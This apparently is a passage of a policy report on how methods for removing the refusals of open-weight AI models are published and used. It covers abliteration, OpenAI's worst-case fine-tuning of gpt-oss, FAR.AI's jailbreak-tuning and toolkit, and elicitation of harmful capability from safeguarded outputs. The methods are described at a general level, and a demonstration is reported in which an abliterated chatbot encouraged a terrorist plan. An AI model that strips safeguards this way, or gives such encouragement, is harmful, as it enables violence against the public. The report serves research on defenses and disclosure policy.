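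Their figures show that the number of new uncensored models began growing more than a year before Arditi and colleagues published, rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Only 548 of the 11,598 models were abliterated, while 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning on data without refusals. Most of the rest were compressed copies. Fine-tuning also worked at least as well as abliteration. In a test with 55 harmful questions, a sample of fine-tuned models answered 78% without refusing, and a sample of abliterated models answered 68%.

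By May 2026, abliterated models had come to outnumber those made by other methods, according to research from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) cited by Michigan Public. NCITE is a research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. In September, NCITE (2026) reported more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023. That is fewer than NPR had reported in May, which is another sign that these totals are approximate.

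Every study that tested modified models found that they complied far more often than the originals. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones, so a typical modified model works largely as labelled. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones, and only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense.

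### What people do with the models

Developers of other software also use modified models. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without refusals. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and 16% were programs for processing documents.

GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category includes programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also any application whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, so not all of them are criminal tools. Nine were dedicated malware generators. The other 75% of applications could be used for good or bad purposes.

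Human reviewers found a much lower share in the earlier study by Lin and colleagues. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing possible applications on GitHub and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. The two studies covered different periods and defined "malicious" differently, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-5 was wrong, but it does show how much the 25% depends on who sorts the applications and by what rules.

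The growth in applications doesn't follow the growth in models either. Programmers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, months before the automated tool existed. 10a Labs attributes this to the growth of a service that lets people install a compressed model with a single command. References to the service appear in 43% of the applications, and 30% use a single family of models that it offers by default. Developers seem to have cared more about easy installation than a wider choice of models.

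An application on GitHub may also have no users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") between them, an average of seven each. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use the models, because the same person may download a model repeatedly, for instance each time they rent a new computer. Sokhansanj tallied 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 models in his study. One popular ordinary model had 38.4 million downloads by itself. Weidmann says that people have downloaded models made with his tool 13 million times, a figure that may also include repeat downloads.

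Direct evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended the automated tool. Several people on X said they used abliterated models to generate pornography. These are claims by strangers on the internet, and none shows that a modified model made a crime possible.

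Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving uncensored models. About 60% advertised applications, and the rest gave advice on building them. Sellers claimed that some of the applications, including the chatbot WormGPT, ran on GPT-J, a model that was on Hugging Face by March 2022. Using GPT-J this way didn't require removing refusals, so criminals were selling these services without help from the 2024 paper.

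Modified models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers can use them to study attacks that an ordinary chatbot won't discuss, and police can use them to simulate a terrorist plot. Because the models run on private computers, nobody can observe what share of their use is legitimate.

### Would the models have existed anyway?

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who supervised the 2024 paper, thought at the time that publishing it was clearly fine. In later comments on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he said he had been wrong about the demand for models without refusals, but still thought such models would have existed anyway.

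The last point is well supported. People were posting hundreds of uncensored models a month that were made by other methods, and those models worked. Someone else would probably have found the refusal direction anyway. One of the paper's co-authors had proposed looking for it in 2023, two others had posted early experiments on the Alignment Forum that year, and other groups were publishing related work on how models represent harmfulness.

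It is much less clear that as many people would have made as many modified models without the refusal-direction technique. Weidmann's tool, which automates the technique described in the paper, drew in several hundred new producers in less than five months. Fine-tuning tools had been available for years without setting off a comparable surge, which suggests that the newer technique did make a difference, though somebody might otherwise have built an equally convenient tool around fine-tuning.

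More modified models don't necessarily mean more harm, because a person with bad intentions needs only one good model, and there were plenty by 2024. Another version adds little unless it is more capable than the others or easier to obtain. The tool probably had its largest effect by shortening the delay after a new release. When a developer publishes a better open-weight model, people who want it without refusals may now have to wait only hours.

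### For and against unrestricted models

Weidmann does not see the spread of these models as a problem to minimize. He told NPR that AI processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. He objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone may ask, which in his view creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep his tool available in case websites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

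Counterterrorism researchers worry most about the privacy that makes these models attractive. When a model runs on someone's own laptop, no company can log the conversations or alert the police. Skeptics often say that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a modified model on a private computer fits this description very well.

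Samuel Hunter, who leads NCITE's work on the subject with Joel Elson, is more concerned about the encouragement models give than about the information. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and that this could push an isolated person further toward violence. In September 2026, NCITE let congressional staff try such models. One staffer asked for a plan for a terrorist attack and received it. NCITE reports that the chatbot replied "Yes, you should" when the staffer asked whether to go ahead.

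The event followed a smaller one in April for members of the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to NCITE (2026). His colleague Andy Ogles was struck that most of the tools were available off the shelf. The demonstrations showed politicians that such models exist and answer harmful requests, but did not compare the answers with what an attacker could find elsewhere. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) cites NCITE research that extremists are increasingly turning to such models.

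Tech Against Terrorism did make that comparison, and its results are relevant to Weidmann's analogy with a search engine. Its evaluators ran web searches for the same requests and graded what each model added. Around a third of the answers gave real help beyond what the searches found. But nearly all the models tested still had their safeguards, so people can often get such help without removing them. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the evaluators presented a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose.

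The organization has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI for operational help. Those cases involve AI tools in general, so they can't be used to estimate how often attackers chose a modified model over an ordinary chatbot.

*Guardrails Under Test* still does not oppose the release of open weights, which it describes as valuable for privacy, cost and national independence. It calls for developers to test how well a model's refusals withstand abliteration before they release the model. It also calls for them to look for ways to build refusal in so deeply that removing it would ruin the model, though nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated such a method.

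Modified models are hard to remove from websites because other people have usually copied them. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original. Three accounts had produced 52% of those copies, so action against a few accounts could affect more of the supply than pursuing a thousand producers. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed models, but other people's copies of them still circulate.

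## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss in 2025: outline published, details reviewed in private

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI removed the model's refusals, as hobbyists do with open-weight models after release, and trained it to score as high as possible on tests of dangerous biology and hacking. OpenAI published an outline of the work, showed more of the details to a few outside reviewers, and kept the modified models to itself.

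OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b with about 117 billion weights and gpt-oss-20b with about 21 billion. OpenAI did its worst-case training on the larger one.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested what an attacker could get from gpt-oss by retraining it, which they called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had instead estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often a model refused harmful requests.

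OpenAI wanted to know whether malicious fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability, a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it could monitor and withdraw, as High in biology.

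OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. It also gave this attacker the in-house software it uses to train its own reasoning models, which a real attacker would not have.

OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earns high scores. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them, and its general abilities did not decline much. To raise its score in biology, OpenAI trained it to solve specialist problems with web search. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

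### Better at biology, hardly better at hacking

OpenAI compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged below High.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's three other tests. It scored above the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but not on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On these, the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

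The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but not by much. Even before the retraining, some other open model matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens their conclusion that releasing it would add little risk. They also warn that such comparisons have limits, because a series of slightly better releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

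The hacking training barely helped. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model did not try to browse the web in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

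OpenAI tried several other elicitation techniques:

- In biology, it had the model answer the same question many times and took the most popular answer. This did not raise the score.
- In hacking, it trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and separately let it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither added more than four percentage points.
- It also estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again.

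For that estimate, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results on the professional challenges. The percentage solved within k attempts was 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)), where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α accounts for repeated attempts tending to fail for the same reasons. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

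The term "worst case" overstates what this training tested, as Wallace and colleagues partly concede. Their training sets were small and their scaffolds basic, and other researchers had got better results from more elaborate scaffolds. They also did not try adding back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. A later team might do better than this one did before the release, even though it was well equipped.

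### What a reader could repeat

Wallace and colleagues address the danger of publishing in one short paragraph. They acknowledge that describing the procedure informs adversaries, but say the benefits of transparency outweigh this concern because they share only "high-level details". They also say they are not releasing the modified models.

The paragraph treats the work as a single procedure, but refusal removal and capability training differ considerably in what OpenAI disclosed about them and in what someone would need to copy them.

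| Level of disclosure | Refusal removal | Biology and hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| Result and cost | Result, but no cost | Results and an assumed budget, but no actual cost |
| General approach | Yes | Yes |
| Data, settings or prompts | No | Names of public datasets and short descriptions of private ones, but no training settings |
| Runnable code | No | No |
| Finished modified model | No | No |

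The right-hand column goes somewhat beyond "high-level details". A reader learns which public datasets OpenAI thought worth using, which biological skill was weakest, and what kind of extra data OpenAI made to improve it. An attacker can also skip the techniques that failed. But the same passages are the best evidence in the paper that OpenAI tried hard, and without them a skeptic would have little reason to believe the low scores.

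A reader with enough money could carry out a similar project by downloading gpt-oss and the public data, finding or writing training software, and working out the settings by trial and error. They could not reproduce OpenAI's result, because the software and some of the data are internal. They also could not fully repeat the measurements, partly because OpenAI has never published its tacit-knowledge test.

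OpenAI hoped the paper would guide other developers planning open-weight releases, and an outline suits that purpose because a company that already trains its own reasoning models can supply the missing settings. But the attacker OpenAI assumed in the paper, who is well funded and has machine-learning experts, could also fill in much of what is missing. Keeping the details "high-level" therefore protects mainly against people who could not have done the expensive training anyway.

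The most surprising omission is how much OpenAI spent. When Palisade's researchers removed the refusals from Llama 2, they withheld their method but emphasized its $200 cost. OpenAI described more of its method but gave only a hypothetical attacker's budget. A government trying to judge how many groups could repeat the work would want to know the real figure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the main safety document for the release, leaves cost estimates for later.

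### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI had three outside parties examine the method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's model card, the three reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, the method and the scaffolds. They could also question the researchers for an hour.

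METR published its own account of the review. OpenAI showed METR what the training data consisted of, which tasks the model had trained on, and transcripts from tests of the retrained model. That model was o4-mini, an earlier closed model, because the draft's preliminary results were for it. METR could therefore judge the training method in detail, but its account of how OpenAI applied the method to gpt-oss relies on the published paper and on what OpenAI told it afterwards.

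OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It says OpenAI reported adopting nine, though METR's own table of what OpenAI implemented adds up to eight. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and says it acted on 11.

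Some of the changes were substantial. METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model's score on ProtocolQA could decide whether OpenAI classed it as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training data closer to the test to strengthen its attempt to raise the score. Someone who had only read the paper could not have asked for either change in time to affect the release.

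OpenAI also explained why it turned down three urgent recommendations. For example, one reviewer wanted it to use a stronger scaffold on every test. OpenAI had tried such scaffolds on some tests and expected little further gain from rerunning the rest with them.

### What the public can verify

METR disclosed that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its post. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but METR did remove one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the draft paper with the published one, and OpenAI considers the contents of drafts confidential.

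The deleted comparison concerned the most important point METR had failed to settle. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning, even with METR. So the public knows that gpt-oss stayed below the threshold for High, but not exactly what that threshold was. METR counts its request for clear criteria as only partly addressed, and its other five urgent recommendations as implemented.

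The STREAM reporting standard lets developers leave sensitive details out of a public report if an independent third party sees them. OpenAI did this fairly well for the training method. Readers don't have the training details, but a competent outsider said that OpenAI took the outsider's main criticisms of the elicitation seriously. The arrangement didn't work for the thresholds, because no outsider saw the missing information. Keeping thresholds secret on safety grounds is also odd, since a cutoff score would not teach anyone to train a dangerous model.

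METR read about the training method and SecureBio helped test a finished model, but OpenAI does not report that any outsider repeated the training. Readers therefore still have to trust OpenAI on whether a different team could have gotten higher scores from gpt-oss. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release is limited. Public evidence supports part of this, since anyone can compare the released model with other open models on public tests, but the retrained models' scores are much harder to check.

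### Unrestricted copies within two weeks

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released the models, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published a version of gpt-oss-20b that would answer requests the original refused, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025). His main aim was to recover something like a base model, and the refusals largely disappeared along with the rest of the chatbot training.

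Morris told VentureBeat that the training took four days on eight high-end GPUs, or 768 GPU hours. OpenAI's original training of the same model took more than 200,000 GPU hours, judging by the figures in its model card. Morris had the idea after a conversation with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, rather than from OpenAI's paper. His training method also differed from the paper's. He released the finished model and his training settings. The model sometimes still behaved like a polite assistant and did somewhat worse on reasoning tasks.

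*Jinx* (2025), published the same month, presents modified open-weight models for safety researchers, who lack the refusal-free versions that AI companies use internally. The Jinx version of gpt-oss-20b refused 2% of harmful requests, down from 99%. Its score for following instructions fell from 78.1 to 65.6, while its score on difficult science questions fell only from 70.9 to 68.6. In contrast to OpenAI, the Jinx team released the finished models but not the recipe, which it described as fairly simple.

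These two models show how little OpenAI could gain by keeping its refusal-removal settings secret. Within the month, anyone who wanted an unrestricted gpt-oss could get a slightly damaged one without reading OpenAI's paper or training anything. Both were versions of the smaller gpt-oss model, though, so they don't show that anyone had matched OpenAI's work on the larger one so quickly.

### Which part is expensive

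Capability training, by contrast, requires experts to assemble the data and engineers to run reinforcement learning on a very large model, as well as computing power. A lack of data, software and experience may hold back the imagined attacker more than the cost of computing. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and the attacker's seven-figure budget could be that large.

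These barriers protect less than they seem to, because the expensive part of the work achieved the least. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and adding the web browser. Removing refusals is cheap, and OpenAI had already trained the released model to use a browser, so someone who copied only those two steps might get most of the improvement without a seven-figure budget. In hacking, where the released model never refused the test problems and browsing didn't help, the expensive training hardly changed the scores.

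The results show only that OpenAI's own specialist training added little to gpt-oss. This may be because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning in coding, mathematics and science before release. A model with less of that training might gain more. Better data might also help, particularly on laboratory procedures, where the model still fell short of the experts after training on OpenAI's data.

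Cost is also a weaker barrier if one group can pay and others can use the result. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate purposes and then releases the weights. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker do not cover that case. Something similar has happened with refusal removal. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* describes a commercial AI service that paid a hobbyist developer for an unrestricted version of a Mistral model. Other people then posted 73 repackaged copies.

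Running a large model can also be expensive. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but some newer open models are far too big for that. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 on a major service that offered access to hosted models in October 2025, so people who wanted an unrestricted version of a very large model would generally have had to pay for their own hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistics barrier because it disappears for ordinary users once somebody hosts such a model and sells access to it.

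### Evaluations of other open-weight models in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *Guardrails Under Test* finds no major open-weight release at all for which the developer published an attempt to remove its own safeguards. That overlooks gpt-oss, but it is a fair description of the rest of the industry.

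Outside testers have filled only part of the gap. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights. The version that Moonshot hosted completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American systems, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. It also attempted to develop exploits despite its safeguards. These results are for the model as Moonshot served it, so they don't show what it could do after retraining, which OpenAI had tried to find out for gpt-oss.

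Tech Against Terrorism tested two models whose refusals had been removed. It didn't need to develop or disclose a removal method, because others had already made these models and posted them for anyone to download. The evaluators could measure worst-case compliance, but they did not try to make the models more capable.

A lone researcher had a harder time with Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. *White Box Attacks on the Best Open Weight Model*, a 2026 forum post, describes several inexpensive ways the researcher tried to adjust the model's internal activity as it ran. These worked very well against its bias in favor of the Chinese Communist Party, but much less well against its refusals. The researcher names the general techniques but withholds most details of how to apply them to harmful requests, to avoid explaining how to make a leading open model help with harm. One person's limited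 attempts can't establish that Kimi K2.5 resists refusal removal, but they suggest that methods that take minutes on a small model may not work as well on a huge one.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a November comparison of refusal-removal techniques, takes a much more open approach. Its author released most of the modified models so that others could check the results on the same weights, because rebuilding them on different hardware did not always produce the same model. Fixed copies would also help researchers test defenses. The decision depended largely on what was already available. Other people had posted versions without refusals for nine of the ten original models, although the author still withheld the modified versions of one of these nine. The author found no such version of the tenth and put the new ones behind a Hugging Face gate, which records who requests them but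 approves every request automatically.

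## Fine-tuning studies that published their methods to help defenders, 2025 to 2026

Two other groups fine-tuned models to see how dangerous they could become. Both published much more than OpenAI had and argued that defenders needed the information. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, released software for removing refusals in July 2025. In January 2026, researchers from MATS, Anthropic and the data company Scale AI described a way to make an open-weight model better at dangerous chemistry. (MATS is the training program in which the Palisade researchers had taken part.) FAR.AI mostly packaged techniques that anyone could already look up, while the 2026 paper made a new idea available to both attackers and defenders.

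### What the Safety Gap Toolkit measures

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAR.AI software that tests a model, removes its refusals and tests it again. The safety gap is the difference between the two results. The software can remove refusals by fine-tuning or with the refusal-direction technique, both of which come from earlier papers.

The most direct test would put realistic questions about weapons to the model and compare its answers with an expert's. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a serious security risk. They multiply two safer measurements instead:

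effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is measured on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. A model that gets 80% of the questions right but complies with only 5% of the dangerous requests scores 0.04 (0.80 × 0.05). If someone removes its refusals, so that it complies with 95% and still knows as much as before, it scores 0.76, and the safety gap is 0.72.

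Those numbers are invented, but the real ones were similar. Most of Meta's Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests before the removal and with up to 95% afterwards, and their accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, so the gap between the released and modified versions widened with size. Anyone who tested only the released versions would have missed this, because most of them scored close to zero whatever their size.

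The result is a rough estimate. The toolkit would overstate the danger if a model did better on harmless exam questions than on dangerous ones.

### Why FAR.AI released the code

Arditi and colleagues, among others, had already released code for removing refusals, but each program was built roughly for one paper's experiments. Results from different programs are hard to compare, because a model that seems to resist tampering may only have faced a weak attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Casper and colleagues. Research on defenses often reported that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but when outsiders attacked, the best defenses lasted several hundred steps. If everyone uses the same removal software and the same grading, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models.

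How evaluators grade a fine-tuned model matters as much as how they remove its safeguards. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the multiple-choice exam did not show this drop.

In a companion post, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the FAR.AI team also points to the 2020 release of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition models. The team believes that release spurred researchers to build sturdier models, and hopes its toolkit will do the same for open-weight language models. The team also wants to make developers more accountable, because it found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed.

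FAR.AI released the code, the dangerous questions and the fine-tuning data. It withheld the answers to the questions to avoid an information hazard. But the fine-tuning data includes a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers, the kind of data that Qi and colleagues withheld in 2023. The paper's impact statement describes the hoped-for benefits but doesn't mention that someone might misuse the code, which is strange because the team had clearly thought about the hazard elsewhere.

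### FAR.AI's fine-tuning study

The same month, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning could make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply fully with harmful requests, even when done through the companies' own paid services. The whole process took less than an hour with GPT-4.1. The team released its training datasets and instructions for repeating the experiments so that companies could test their services against known attacks.

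The impact statement in *Jailbreak-Tuning* argues first that the attack combines known techniques in an intuitive way, so motivated attackers would probably find it themselves. It adds that the attack already worked, which made better defenses urgent, and that FAR.AI had told "some affected companies" before publishing. In the conclusion, however, Murphy and colleagues call the attack a "novel and highly effective attack paradigm". An intuitive combination can still be new, so the two descriptions don't quite contradict each other. But the more novel the attack was, the more attackers could learn from it, so the claim of novelty weakens the first argument.

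Murphy and colleagues also found that the attacks researchers published in 2023 no longer worked on fine-tuning services, because the companies had improved their filters. This supports telling companies about weaknesses, since they can evidently fix some of them. It also means that attackers lacked a working version of the best-known attacks, and the 2025 study supplied a replacement.

The idea was already public by July 2025, largely because FAR.AI had published it. Some of the same researchers had demonstrated it on GPT-4o in 2024, and *Illusory Safety* (February 2025) described FAR.AI's tests of the strongest fine-tunable models from all three companies. The July release mainly made the attack easier to repeat. The claim that others would soon have found it is harder to judge, because nobody can know how long they would have taken without the earlier publications.

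The new attack added little risk for open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues compared nine attacks on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The strongest version of FAR.AI's attack averaged 0.84, while ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82. The added risk therefore fell mostly on closed models, whose owners can tighten their filters or stop selling fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues say they have no solution. They advise companies and policymakers to assume that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will do anything it is asked.

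### Whether the releases helped defenders

*TamperBench* is the best evidence so far that other researchers had a use for these releases. It uses FAR.AI's dangerous questions as one of its tests and the fine-tuning attack as one of its methods. Three of its eleven authors work at FAR.AI, so the evidence is not fully independent. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses against tampering. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general exam.

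The researchers themselves then applied seven published defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. A defense called TAR had looked somewhat better on the first test, but the defended model scored about 18% on the general exam, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version, a loss that would make it very hard to sell.

The shared software did help the team improve some defenses. Better settings for one defense cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but the same defense failed against the full-strength version. So the releases have helped researchers discover that their defenses don't work, but haven't yet led to one that does. This is still useful to know, because a developer who believed the original claims might release a more dangerous model.

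### The January 2026 paper

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that an open-weight model can get better at harmful tasks when it is trained on harmless answers from a guarded model. The training adds capability rather than removing refusals, and it doesn't require getting past the guarded model's refusals.

The team tested the effect on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. It measured how much of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model the training closed:

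gap recovered = (trained model − original open model) ÷ (unrestricted stronger model − original open model)

Training recovered 39% of the gap in scores between Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards. For the smallest open model, it recovered 25%. When the team took the harmless answers used in training from a newer Claude model, the figure for Llama rose to 71% of the same gap, so the danger may grow as guarded models improve.

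The team graded written instructions, and a single error can ruin a chemical procedure, so the result doesn't mean that the trained model gets someone 40% of the way to a weapon. An AI judge graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers. It agreed with human chemical weapons experts in 88% of comparisons, but it caught only about half of the mistakes that the team had planted to test it. An older method, which counts technical keywords, caught about a tenth of them and put the recovered gap at 61.5%, so the lower headline figure is more credible.

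Refusals still gave some protection. In a matched comparison, training on openly harmful answers recovered 51% of the gap, while training on harmless answers recovered 34%. An attacker limited to harmless answers therefore gained about a third less.

Kaunismaa and colleagues started with open models whose refusals others had already removed, which they downloaded from Hugging Face. They therefore had no removal method to disclose, but many such models are available there, and attackers can start from them too.

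### The ethics statement

Kaunismaa and colleagues admit that releasing the work "poses risks" but give several reasons for doing it anyway. They point out that other researchers have published methods that help attackers in the short term. They also argue that keeping the finding secret would be "security through obscurity", which doesn't stop adversaries from finding the same weakness. They told model developers about the results before publication and left out dangerous details.

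The precedents are not very close. Three of the four papers the statement cites are about prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and the company that hosts the model can try to train it against them. Only the fourth, which shows how people can combine safe models for harmful ends, raises the same difficulty as the team's method. The team acknowledges that both call for new safeguards spread across several companies. Even a close precedent would not show that publishing the methods turned out well.

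The argument against relying on obscurity supports publishing the finding more strongly than publishing the details. Developers and governments need to know that filtering a model's harmful answers is not enough, even though disclosing that fact creates much of the risk, which makes it an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. The argument does not justify publishing every prompt as well.

The paper nevertheless includes a reproducibility statement, according to which the appendices contain "all relevant prompts" and further details of the exact experimental setup, except for the tasks, the grading rubrics and examples for several prompts. These exceptions are compatible with the rest of the statement, but reproducibility and security still conflict, because details that help an honest researcher repeat the training also help everyone else, including attackers.

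The omissions also protect something different from the method. A rubric for a chemical weapons task lists technical terms from good answers, so publishing it could leak hazardous chemistry. Withholding it is sensible for that reason. But an attacker doesn't need the tasks or rubrics to repeat the training, only to measure how well it worked. (The paper prints one of the eight tasks as an example anyway.)

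### How much advance notice can achieve

In ordinary software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor writes a patch, and the researcher then publishes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) explains that this works because defenders temporarily know more than attackers, so they can ship the patch before anyone is likely to exploit the flaw. It also warns that AI agents are eroding this advantage by making it easy for many people to find the same flaw.

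FAR.AI's notice fits this model fairly well, at least for the closed services, whose owners can improve their filters. The 2026 team's notice fits it badly because the guarded model's developer sees only harmless questions and answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested an experimental system with much stricter filters and obtained a similar gain, even though it refused 99.9% of their harmless chemistry questions. A company using such filters would turn away a great many legitimate users and might still not stop the attack.

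They suggest that companies could vet customers who want advanced scientific help, and that developers of open-weight models could test for this kind of gain before release. They concede that neither is perfect. Companies also have some measures, such as usage limits, monitoring for coordinated activity and legal action, against competitors who copy a model by training on its answers. But *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes defenses against such copying as still at an early stage.

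Warning a company also helps only if someone there reads the warning. Researchers who found a different attack reported it to Anthropic twice in spring 2026 and received no meaningful feedback, according to *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026). OpenAI thanked them and passed the report on. The researchers held back their findings to give the companies more time, noting that such attacks are hard to fix. The 2026 elicitation team had an advantage because several of its members worked at Anthropic and its main results used Anthropic's models.

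*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends warning affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. Neither FAR.AI's impact statement nor the 2026 ethics statement specifies how far in advance the companies were warned or what they did in response.

### Convenience and new knowledge

| Work | Kind of method | What the team released | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Refusal removal with two known techniques | Code, fine-tuning data and test questions | Mostly convenience |
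| Murphy and colleagues | Refusal removal by fine-tuning, including through paid services | Datasets and instructions for repeating the experiments | Convenience, and a stronger attack on closed models |
| Kaunismaa and colleagues | Capability training of models without refusals | The approach, prompts and setup, without the tasks and rubrics | A new idea, and help in carrying it out |

Most published objections concern the field's general habits rather than these papers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit of research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, criticizes the public release of source code for at least 39% of the prototypes, since any criminal can download it. It calls for researchers to agree on a common practice for disclosing ways around safeguards. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) criticizes the field for favoring attack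 research over defense research. Among 1,162 citations in 16 review papers, attack studies outnumbered defense studies by 1.24 to 1, and in another 21 surveys the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

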